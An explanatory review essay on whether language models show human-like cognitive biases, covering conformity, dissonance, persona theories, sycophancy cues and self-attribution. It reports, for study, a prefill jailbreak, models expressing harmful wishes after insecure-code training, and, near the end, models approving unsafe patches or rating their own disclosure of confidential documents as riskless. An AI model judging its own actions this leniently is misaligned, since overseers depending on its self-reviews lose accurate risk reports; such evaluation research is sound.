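In one experiment, Bose adapted Solomon Asch's study of conformity. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. About a third of the responses matched the actors' answer, although the right one was obvious. Bose gave a model a transcript containing the wrong answers of five scripted participants and then asked it to answer. Some prompts described this as a routine group task and others as a replication of the Asch experiment. In half of the runs, Bose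 also replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols so that the model could not just recall the textbook version.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials with lines when the experiment wasn't named, but it conformed in 83.3% of trials when it was. It often stated the correct answer and then explained that it was following the group. When invented symbols replaced the lines, naming the experiment produced conformity in only 39.2% of trials. Two models from Meta's Llama family hardly conformed in any of these conditions. But when Bose named the experiment and also told the larger Llama model that it was warm, cooperative and valued harmony, it conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% with symbols, which suggests that it was drawing on the textbook version of the experiment in particular.

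An evaluator would find gpt-oss-120B far more conformist than people if the prompt named the experiment, and not conformist at all if it didn't. The second finding is a better guide to the model's behaviour in an office, where nobody would tell it that it was in an Asch replication. However, telling a model this may amount to instructing it to behave like one of Asch's participants, as Bose acknowledges. The preprint also tested only three models on this task, at one temperature setting.

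Lehr and colleagues never told GPT-4o that it was in a dissonance experiment, although they used phrases common in such experiments. Bose has not tested whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognizes an experiment from such cues, as it does when the experiment is named. Contamination of this kind could therefore explain the choice effect, but nobody has shown that it does. An evaluator could reduce the risk by inventing a politician, describing him in the prompt, and offering the choice in wording that earlier experiments have not used.

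### Whether a score means the same thing

Psychologists test whether a questionnaire measures extraversion by checking whether high scorers also behave differently from low scorers in other settings, for example by going to more parties. This requires comparing many people. A researcher who gives the questionnaire to a single model a hundred times may get consistent scores, but has no comparable evidence about what those scores predict.

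Lehr and colleagues found that answers to their four questions about Putin tended to move together, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency) of 0.84 in the first study and 0.79 in the second. Those values are respectable, but an essay that pushes all four answers up or down will make them move together whether or not they reflect an attitude. It would be stronger evidence of an attitude if the same essay changed how GPT-4o performed a different task, such as choosing which facts about Putin to put in a news summary.

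Some scores depend on settings that have no human equivalent, such as temperature. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones*, researchers gave three OpenAI models a short personality questionnaire in Spanish 100 times at each temperature. GPT-4o's average extraversion score rose from 0.26 at temperature 0 to 3.41 at temperature 0.5, while its average neuroticism score fell from 4.68 to 2.82. The averages of the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed much less.

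This can happen without any change in the model. Suppose a model gives the extraverted answer to each of six questions a probability of 45% at temperature 1. Its average score will be 2.7 out of 6. At temperature 0 the program always picks the likelier answer, so the score drops to 0. It would be odd to describe the model as moderately sociable in the first case and extremely withdrawn in the second.

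A model can also get the same result as people for a different reason. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B showed no anchoring when it estimated real quantities that it knew, and almost total anchoring when the quantities were invented. The model might have a strong bias that knowledge suppresses. But if someone asks for the price of an imaginary commodity and mentions one number, that number is the only information available, and using it may be reasonable. A score that would indicate an error in a person who knows something about the subject might therefore not indicate one in a model that can't know anything about it.

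Failure on a human test is ambiguous too. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* examines performance on tests that require working out what another person knows or believes. It concludes that GPT models may be able to make such inferences but not make them spontaneously when the situation is uncertain. A grader who records only whether the final answer is correct could not distinguish this from an inability to make the inferences.

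Linguists have had a similar dispute over asking models whether sentences are grammatical. An earlier study found that three models performed almost at chance and gave unstable answers. Hu and colleagues replied that such questions systematically underestimate what models know about grammar, and that other evidence showed agreement with human judgements. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) defend the finding, arguing that judging people and models by different standards overestimates the models. Giving both the same test does not guarantee that it measures the same ability, but changing it for the model's benefit makes the comparison harder to interpret.

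### Too sensitive to wording, and not sensitive enough

A useful test should give the same result when the evaluator changes the wording but keeps the meaning. With language models, the result often changes. Bose describes a study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models, which separated random variation from variation due to the prompt's wording. For most of the biases, wording contributed more of the uncertainty than random variation did. Many effects that looked significant when the analysis counted every trial separately were no longer significant when it treated each wording as one observation.

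The opposite failure also occurs. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly. They changed a few letters or words in 30 of the scenarios to give them very different meanings. For instance, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They asked 374 people and four models to rate the actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original or the reworded set.

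On the original scenarios, every model's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The reason was that people changed their ratings more than the models did:

| Rater | Average change after rewording (points) | Correlation between original and reworded ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.83 |
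| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 |

On average, people rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.6 and one to release rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. CENTAUR did little better than Llama, even though it is a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

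Schröder and colleagues explain this by how machine learning models generalize. A model trained on text can be expected to do well on text whose sequence of tokens resembles its training data. Two sentences that differ by one letter are similar in this sense even when they mean opposite things, so a model's agreement with people on familiar items is poor evidence that it will agree with them on new ones.

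The experiment supports that warning better than it supports the general theory. Some of the new scenarios are close to nonsense, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and it is hard to say what the right moral rating would be. Both people and models were told that strange wording was deliberate, but the models also received example scenarios with ratings. All four models are now old, and Schröder and colleagues note that failures with negations and opposites have become less frequent as models have grown. A current model may well notice the word "rightfully". If it does, the evaluator learns that this failure is gone, but still can't be sure how the model will handle the next unfamiliar case.

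They also mainly argue against psychologists using models in place of human participants, which is a separate question from whether models are biased. A model can be a poor stand-in for people and still make systematic errors, including a large consistency shift. Their results are therefore evidence against assuming that a model will err as people do, but not against using human experiments as a checklist of things to try. The methodological guide *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) likewise reports that models show human-like error patterns in some tasks but often fail to reproduce the variety of human answers.

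The checklist of human biases needs additions when it is used to evaluate language models. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) argued this early, in a letter to the *Proceedings* titled *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*. Evaluators should check two things that no psychologist studying people would think to test: whether a model's personality changes with the temperature setting, and whether its moral judgement stays the same when "wrongfully" is replaced by "rightfully".

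### "Just a next-word predictor"

Critics sometimes argue more simply that a language model only predicts the next word, so it cannot have biases or any cognition. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) reply in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that a simple training objective can produce a complex system. Evolution favoured organisms that left more descendants, but calling people "next-child producers" would explain little about human thought.

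They also give a reason why learning to predict text might produce something human-like. People write with motives, such as wanting to persuade a reader or avoid looking foolish. A program that captures those motives will better predict what people write next, so training rewards it for capturing them. Chat models also go through further training after they learn to predict text.

This reply defeats the short argument but does not show that models have human-like biases, and Hussain and colleagues say they make no positive case for cognition in models. They also exempt critics who identify specific failures from their criticism. Schröder and colleagues describe a model as rolling an enormous die to choose each word, but they derive a prediction from their account and test it, so the charge of dismissing models by definition does not apply to their experiment. Cummins and colleagues also offer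 an experiment, but their remark that any effect can be explained through the context window would not settle the question on its own, any more than the slogan does.

Hussain and colleagues make the related complaint that people who dismiss a model's performance as memorization often give no evidence of how much the model relies on memory, and forget that people rely on it too. Bose begins to supply that evidence by comparing textbook tasks with invented ones, and finds that the reliance on memory differs between models and between effects.

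Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend separating a system's observable behaviour from claims about the capacities behind it, and judging each capacity on its own evidence. By that standard, GPT-4o's shift and its sensitivity to choice do not show that it has a drive towards consistency. The argument from training also leaves open the possibility that a program uses what it has learned about how motives shape people's writing to continue the words of a particular kind of author, without having the motives itself.

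## The case that the bias belongs to a character the model is playing

Some researchers think of a chat model as a program that generates a character's lines, much as a novelist can write convincing lines for a snob without being one. They would attribute a human-like bias to the character. On this view, GPT-4o's shift over Putin is real, and a similar shift could still mislead an employer, but it may change or disappear when the model plays a different character.

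### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed this view for base models, which have gone through only the first stage of training and continue documents. To make one hold a conversation, a developer adds to its context window a short script that introduces a helpful assistant and gives a few sample exchanges. The most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say next, so the model tends to generate that. The script only sketches the assistant and the conversation fills in the rest, so a user can turn the character into someone quite different, sometimes without meaning to.

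Unlike an actor, who usually knows his part before the play begins, the model never settles on one character. Many characters could have produced the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but a chat model generates each answer to fit the earlier ones without having picked an object. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

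GPT-4o's rating of Putin may be like the object in this game. There may have been no rating until the experimenters asked for one, and by then the context window contained an essay that the rating had to fit. In symbols, the probability of a rating *r* after a text *x* is

*P*(*r* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *c*, *x*) × *P*(*c* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the characters *c* who might have written the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the author is equally likely to be an admirer of Putin, who would rate him 5, or a critic, who would rate him 3. The average rating is then 4. If 80% of admirers but only 20% of critics would volunteer to write in his praise, an essay written by choice raises the probability of an admirer to 80% and the average rating to 4.6. If everyone obeys an order to write, an essay written under orders reveals nothing about its author, and the average stays at 4.

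This simple version predicts an effect of choice without assuming any drive towards consistency. However, it predicts no shift when the model is ordered to write the essay, and most of GPT-4o's shift occurred in that condition. To explain that part, a supporter has to add another assumption, such as that the essay's tone carries over.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest testing whether a model is making up an answer by asking it the same question repeatedly from the same point. A model that is making up an answer will give widely varying ones, while a model that has learned a fact, even a false one, will keep giving the same answer. GPT-4o's ratings don't clearly fit either pattern. They hardly varied between runs of the same prompt, as if the model had a stored opinion, yet swapping the essay moved them by a point or more. This could happen because the text narrows down the character and the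 character determines the rating, but it would fit equally well if the text influenced the rating directly, so repeating the question can't separate the two accounts.

### How training selects an assistant

Commercial chat models are base models that have been trained further, and Shanahan and colleagues warned that the distinction between the model and its characters might break down after such training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it largely survives. They say that a model learns during pretraining (the first stage) to simulate many people, fictional characters and machines, because this helps it predict text. Later training selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the model, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a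 character in a story.

Their evidence comes partly from the odd ways training generalizes. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests found that the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The same training did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that insecure code suggests a malicious author when nobody asked for it, but only a cooperative one when somebody did. Researchers have also found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being an assistant. It also exists in the pretrained versions of the models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

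The view predicts that a consistency shift depends on who is speaking and why. A believable columnist who has praised a politician will go on rating him highly, but a believable ghostwriter won't, because he writes for whoever pays him. The same model should therefore shift more when its instructions cast it as a columnist than as a ghostwriter, and more when the essay appears to state the speaker's opinion than when it appears to be an exercise.

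If so, the essay experiment is hard for this view to explain. An assistant resembles the ghostwriter because it drafts speeches and essays on request, and the experimenters both requested the essay and told GPT-4o to disregard it. If GPT-4o was playing the assistant well, it should have shifted very little. A supporter could reply that GPT-4o played the part badly, and Marks and colleagues do explain some failures this way. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They suspect that the model was trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and failed. They may be right, but a theory is difficult to refute if it attributes human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to poor acting.

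The example also shows that these models do not always stand by what they have said. In other cases they do so very firmly. Marks and colleagues mention that people can often get a model to answer a harmful request by starting its reply for it with words like "Sure, I'm happy to help".

### Three theories of attitude change as characters

Matyas and colleagues give the most detailed example of a bias that depends on how someone sets up a character. They used Concordia, a software library for simulations styled after tabletop role-playing games. One program acts as game master, describing the scene and deciding what happens, while a language model plays a participant with an invented personality and childhood memories. They kept the model the same and varied only the theory-based questions.

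For Festinger's theory, the model first listed three of the character's attitudes and three of her beliefs. In one run, a participant called Priya found a peg-turning task boring but agreed, for $5, to tell the next participant, Bob, that it was enjoyable. The model identified a conflict, proposed three ways to resolve it, and picked the thought that $5 was a fair price for a small favour. That thought went into Priya's memory and influenced what she did next. The version limited to threats to her self-image came from Elliot Aronson's self-consistency theory. The three questions for Bem's theory were what kind of person she was, what kind of situation she was in, and what such a person would do in it.

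The characters went through three classic experiments. In the first, they rated household products, chose one of two to keep, and rated them again. People tend to raise their rating of the product they chose, especially when the choice was close. The second was Festinger and Carlsmith's dull task, with the payments raised to $5 and $200 to allow for inflation. In the third, the experimenter told some characters that they would have to eat a dead earthworm, made them wait ten minutes, and then offered to let them measure it instead. In the original study, 80% of people in this position ate the worm anyway, apparently because they had come to terms with it while waiting.

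The table gives averages over 50 runs per condition, along with the results from people. The "plain" character answered none of the theory-based questions.

| Measure | People | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating of chosen product, close choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Same, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of dull task (−5 to +5), small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
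| Same, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Same, control group | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ate the worm after expecting to have to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm after a free choice from the start | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

The simulations of all three theories reproduced the direction of the human results, which supports the idea that one model can show a bias or not depending on the character. But Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting the scenes until this happened. Early characters treated the peg task as a meditation exercise or rejected gadgets because they distrusted corporations, and one complained that the worm study broke research ethics rules. The researchers responded by giving the characters memories, such as finding the pegs tedious or considering $5 very little money. In the Festinger version, they also told the model that people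 usually rationalize what they have done instead of reversing it. The simulations therefore show that a model can act out each theory when given this much direction, but not that it would behave this way without it.

### Did the plain character really not shift?

Matyas and colleagues write that the plain character showed no attitude change in any condition, and they conclude that the shifts came from the structure of the simulation and not from the language model alone. The product and worm experiments fit their description of the plain character, but the dull-task ratings don't. Plain characters failed to reproduce the effect of payment, since they rated the task about as highly for $200 as for $5. But those who had agreed to call the task enjoyable rated it higher than the control group did, by 0.75 points when paid $5 and 0.93 points when paid $200. Given the reported standard errors,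 neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

This makes the contrast with GPT-4o smaller than it first appears. GPT-4o also shifted a good deal when it had an external reason for writing, which was an order to do so. In both studies a model gave higher ratings when the context contained praise, or a promise of praise, for the thing it was rating. In the product experiment, choosing a coffee maker added no argument for coffee makers to the text, and the plain character's rating barely moved. An ordinary context effect would explain this pattern without any theory of attitude change.

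Other differences could account for the rest. GPT-4o had 600 words of its own advocacy in its context window, while the plain character had a planted memory of agreeing to a favour and a brief conversation with Bob. The scenes repeatedly described the pegs as boring, which would keep ratings low, whereas nothing in the essay experiment told GPT-4o what to think of Putin. In the worm experiment, the plain character had to choose an action instead of giving a rating, and mild rationalization might never make a character eat a worm when it could measure it instead. The researchers also tuned the scenes to make the theory-based characters work, but not the plain one. Finally, the plain character ran on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a small model from 2024. Running one model through both experiments would show how much each of these differences matters.

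Developers can also train a model to play biased characters. In *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compiled descriptions of 144 psychological processes, including cognitive biases, and 100 personality traits, and wrote them into characters in 11,359 scenarios. Another model marked the performances against a checklist, on a scale from −100% to 100%. Training on these scenarios raised a small model's score for expressing the assigned patterns from 18.6% to 25.7% (the model was Qwen3-8B). Gemini 3 Pro, without this training, scored 41.3%. So a bias can be part of a role, but even strong models only partly reproduce it as the psychological literature describes it.

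### Where in training the biases come from

If later training created the biases along with the Assistant, changing the data used in that training should change the biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose finished versions had different biases, and trained each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, since randomness in training can also change a model's behaviour.

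Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases by comparing pairs of prompts. To test anchoring, for example, one prompt asked how much of a budget to allocate, and the other first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1, with a positive score meaning a bias in the same direction as people's. They then checked which models had similar scores across the 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. Changing the random seed made only a small difference. They found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on two shared datasets.

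This is evidence against the idea that assistant training creates the biases. It is consistent with the view of Marks and colleagues that the characters come from pretraining and that later training selects among them. But it doesn't favour their view over the view that pretraining simply teaches a model to continue text in the same manner, because the biases would begin in pretraining on either view.

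In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied something closer to a consistency shift. They gave models multiple-choice questions with one of four cues pointing to a wrong option: a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example with the wrong answer marked as correct. They then looked for the attention heads that caused models to switch to the wrong option. Attention heads are small components that determine what earlier text a model draws on at each step. In three of five models, resetting just eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, pooled over the four kinds of cue.

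That overlap is a problem for the idea that the model switches because its character wants to stay consistent with an earlier answer. An irrelevant fact gives the character no commitment to keep, yet it influenced the model's choice largely through the same heads as a supposed earlier answer. A general tendency to pick whichever option the text points to would explain both effects. Gupta and colleagues found that these heads play only a modest role in sycophancy (agreeing with the user) when models write free-form answers, so the essay experiment may work differently.

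Their other results give the character view more support. Most of the base models followed cues in plain text, so the tendency existed before any assistant training. In a chat format, one base model followed cues much more often after training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. Even without this training, placing eight ordinary chat turns before the question raised the model's rate of switching from 22% to 69% on questions where a finished assistant model switches. The same eight texts without the user and assistant labels did not increase the cue's influence. Framing the text as a conversation with an assistant therefore mattered, though Gupta and colleagues could not establish whether the labels alone were enough.

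*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about base models. It reports that they almost never follow such cues, and that later training makes the internal direction associated with those cues three to five times stronger. Gupta and colleagues point out that such a comparison can mislead, because most of the base models they tested could barely answer questions in a chat format, and a model that rarely gets the right answer has few chances to abandon it. When they tested both kinds of model in plain text, the apparent increase from later training reversed or disappeared in three of four cases.

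Later training can still make a bias stronger. Gupta and colleagues found that the final stage, reinforcement learning, increased the influence of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through its training. Part of the model's bias stayed near the pretrained level, while another part grew at every later stage. The total rose from 35.8% after the first of these later stages to 51.5% after the last.

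### Training a character's beliefs

General instruction data come from many voices. Training on a single voice can have a much larger effect, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found with ten models in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with one of six beliefs about himself, for example that he was incapable or that he was capable. They trained each model on about 343 reactions per belief, which almost never named the belief. They then had it choose between six replies to each of 96 situations in a questionnaire written by clinicians.

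The researchers tested the models on kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how the speaker explains an event or copes with it. Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. The effect extended to unrelated tasks. Models trained to sound incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to sound capable, on factual questions that both could answer correctly. Describing the same character in the prompt, without any training, reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 tests.

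A developer who trains a model to sound modest may therefore also change how it judges what it knows. However, a bias that begins as a trait of one character can end up affecting much of what the model does. When Wu and colleagues replaced the training role with a standard assistant prompt or no prompt, the shift in belief kept 44% to 88% of its size. The models' judgements of other people also changed, including those of a person who never appeared in the training data.

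### If the character never changes

The main objection to this view is that the character is the only system users deal with. If a company offers one assistant to millions of people and it makes the same error with all of them, it makes no practical difference to them that the model could have played someone else. Shanahan and colleagues partly concede this. They write that once role play has real effects, for example through a program that can send email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

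Some traits of the Assistant persist even where the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message announcing the result of a coin flip. Heads meant a task the model prefers, and tails meant one it avoids. In one example, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

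The objection is right if the character is stable, but an evaluator has to measure whether it is. Marks and colleagues cite research in which emotional conversations caused models to drift from their usual assistant character. The larger Llama model Bose tested began to conform once the prompt named Asch's experiment and gave it a cooperative character. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes the company's efforts to shape its models' characters as "more of an art than a science", which suggests even a developer can't assume it has produced the character it intended.

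Neither Lehr and colleagues nor Cummins and colleagues varied the character in the essay experiment. An evaluator could easily do so by requesting the same essays and ratings from a model with no special instructions, with the instructions of the product that will use it, and with instructions to act as a columnist or a ghostwriter. If the shift stays about the same size, the evaluator can reasonably treat it as a property of the model. If it appears only for the columnist, the evaluator would be wrong to warn about the model in general, or to conclude from the ghostwriter's results that the model is free of the bias.

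## Does it matter that the model wrote the earlier text itself?

GPT-4o rated Putin higher after a favourable essay than after a hostile one, whether the model had written the essay or the user had supplied it. The simplest version of the context view predicts this, because on that view only the content of the earlier text matters. It also predicts that moving the same text from an assistant turn to a user turn will change nothing. On the human-like view the move should matter, because people defend what they have said or chosen. The character view could fit either result, though a believable speaker usually stands by his own words more firmly than by a stranger's.

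These predictions are hard to separate using an essay, because six hundred words of praise contain arguments, factual claims and a tone, any of which could influence a rating no matter who wrote the essay. Later experiments have either used earlier text with almost no content or kept the content the same and changed where it appears.

### An answer shown or hidden

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the earlier text was a single-letter answer. The researchers worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked it questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is (a) 16.8 or (b) 25.3, and it replied in a fixed form, "My answer is: b". A second prompt repeated the question and the reply, added advice from another language model, and asked for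 a final answer. In half of the conditions, the researchers replaced the letter in the first reply with "xx" and told the model they had done so.

Replacing the letter removed every trace of the first choice from the context window. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember what they said a minute ago.

The experimenters also measured the model's confidence without asking it for a number, using the probabilities it gave to "a" and "b" when it had to produce one of them. Raw probabilities are often too extreme, so they used 40,000 separate questions to find the temperature at which confidence best matched accuracy. Ideally, answers with 80% confidence would then be right 80% of the time. For Gemma 3 12B, this temperature was 3.3. They used it only to measure confidence, and the model still picked its answers at a temperature of 1.

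The prompt described a fictional adviser, another model trained on the same data and known to be right in some percentage of cases, from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer was the same option Gemma had picked, the other option, or "xx", which conveyed nothing. The three kinds of advice, six accuracies and two ways of presenting the first answer gave 36 conditions, each with 2,000 questions.

Gemma 3 12B switched to the other option in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible, averaged over all the advice. When the answer was visible and the adviser's choice was blank, it never switched. When the answer was hidden and the adviser's choice was blank, it switched in roughly 12% of cases, judging from the reported averages. Kumaran and colleagues attribute those switches to chance and to the model's sensitivity to small differences between the prompts.

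The model's measured confidence is better evidence of a bias than its sticking to an answer, since a judge who has learned nothing new has no reason to switch. Making the first answer visible raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the letter contained no information about the city that the model couldn't work out again from the question. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, which means being more confident in an option because one has already chosen it.

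Three other models showed the same bias:

| Model | Drop in switching when the answer was visible (percentage points) | Switched after opposing advice, answer hidden | Switched after opposing advice, answer visible | Rise in confidence when the answer was visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 |
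| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available |

GPT-4o, the model from the essay experiment, differs from the rest. With no advice, making its answer visible cut its switching from 35.2% to 0.7%. But when an adviser disagreed, it switched more than 80% of the time, even with its answer visible. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, could not be compared because it switched more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed.

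To test whether the models were just copying the last answer in the text, the experimenters gave Gemma a task it could do perfectly, identifying which of two two-digit numbers was even, and put the wrong answer in its earlier turn. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own correct one, so it was not simply copying. It kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though the average includes trials in which the adviser also recommended the wrong answer.

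Another possibility is that text in the context window has more influence than knowledge stored in the parameters. The experimenters made up cities with four-letter names and listed the latitudes of 400 of them in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the window. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. Most of the bias remained. The study's main text says that the gap between the two rates is not significantly different from the original one, but a figure caption says that it is significantly smaller.

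### How far advice should change a judge's mind

The stated accuracies make it possible to calculate how much the advice should have mattered. Suppose a judge has a confidence of 0.75 in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks a. If b is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If a is correct, the adviser has got it right, which happens 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the judge's confidence in b should become

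(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.225 / 0.400 = 0.5625.

The judge should be less sure of b but should still choose it. If the adviser had agreed, confidence in b should have risen to 0.875.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B reacted to opposing advice far more strongly than this. On average, its confidence fell by 2.58 times the amount given by Bayes' rule. If that average applied to the example, confidence in b would fall by 0.48 instead of 0.19, to about 0.27, and the model would switch to a. Its response to supporting advice was almost correct, with confidence rising by 1.095 times the proper amount. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice, by factors of 3.40 and 2.44.

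Under Bayes' rule, a judge should switch answers only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the judge's own confidence. But Gemma 3 12B had an even chance of switching at a confidence of 0.96 when the adviser's accuracy was 70%, at 0.92 when it was 60%, and at 0.77 when it was 50%. On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing, and the prompt described 50% as random chance.

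Bayes' rule as used here assumes that the two models make mistakes independently. According to the prompt, they were trained on the same data, so they might share some mistakes. Shared mistakes would not justify the overreaction in the example. If both models were right at once 60% of the time, rather than the 52.5% expected under independence, confidence in b after the disagreement should be 0.60, slightly higher than the figure calculated under independence.

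A visible answer made the model too confident, and opposing advice made it not confident enough. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how far, on average, the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the confidence given by Bayes' rule. After opposing advice, the difference was −0.300 for Gemma 3 12B with its answer hidden and +0.086 with it visible. For Gemma 3 27B, it was −0.338 and +0.007. So when an adviser disagreed, the choice-supportive bias brought the models closer to Bayes' rule, on average, by offsetting their underconfidence. These averages can hide errors that cancel out, but they suggest that removing one bias from a model can make its judgement worse if the other remains.

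Consistency alone also doesn't easily explain the overreaction, because a model driven mainly by consistency would not abandon its answer when an adviser no better than chance disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences has made models too deferential. They add that sycophancy usually means giving too much weight to both agreement and disagreement, whereas these models gave too much weight only to disagreement. They therefore propose two separate mechanisms, and repeat this conclusion in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

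### When the answer came from another model

If a visible answer influences a model only as a piece of text, it should have the same influence whoever gave it. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment but told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma switched away from that answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The difference was not significant, so the choice-supportive bias had disappeared.

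Gemma gave weight to its own earlier answer and ignored another model's. A rational judge might well do the reverse. Gemma's own answer adds almost nothing to what Gemma can work out again from the question, while another model's answer is new evidence if that model does better than chance.

However, besides naming a different author, the new prompt included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer. Some of the difference could therefore come from doubt about the answer's quality. The comparison would have been fairer if the new prompt had given the other model's accuracy as about 75%, the same as Gemma's. Kumaran and colleagues also report no such test for the other models.

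They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency and not from anchoring on whatever answer is visible. The evidence against anchoring is fairly good, but the evidence for a drive is weaker. In the text that models learn from, a speaker who has said "b" usually keeps saying "b", while one speaker's answer is a less reliable predictor of the next speaker's. A program that had learned only this pattern would stick to its own answers and not to other people's, even without a drive to be consistent.

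### The same code in a different turn

People often ask a language model to check work that it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied this in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had the models rate the same work in three formats. In the baseline format, the work appeared in a user turn in a new conversation, and the prompt did not say who had written it. In the previous-turn format, the work appeared in an assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the work and the rating were both part of one answer. They define self-attribution bias as a tendency to rate the same work more favourably in the previous-turn and same-turn formats than in the baseline.

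Their test on computer code has a clear standard of correctness because it uses SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that a correct solution passes. The models wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. The experimenters then ran the tests to see whether it worked. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve so that there would be many wrong patches to detect.

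AUROC measures how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counted as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. This means the judge put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in the baseline format, and about 11 in 100 when the patch was in the same turn.

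The AUROC fell because the models' ratings of their own recent patches rose considerably for failing patches but less for passing ones. If the models had added a point to every rating, the order of the patches would have stayed the same, and so would the AUROC.

The effect was sometimes much larger in tests where models judged how risky an action was. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the patch was presented as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when asked after it had disclosed them itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

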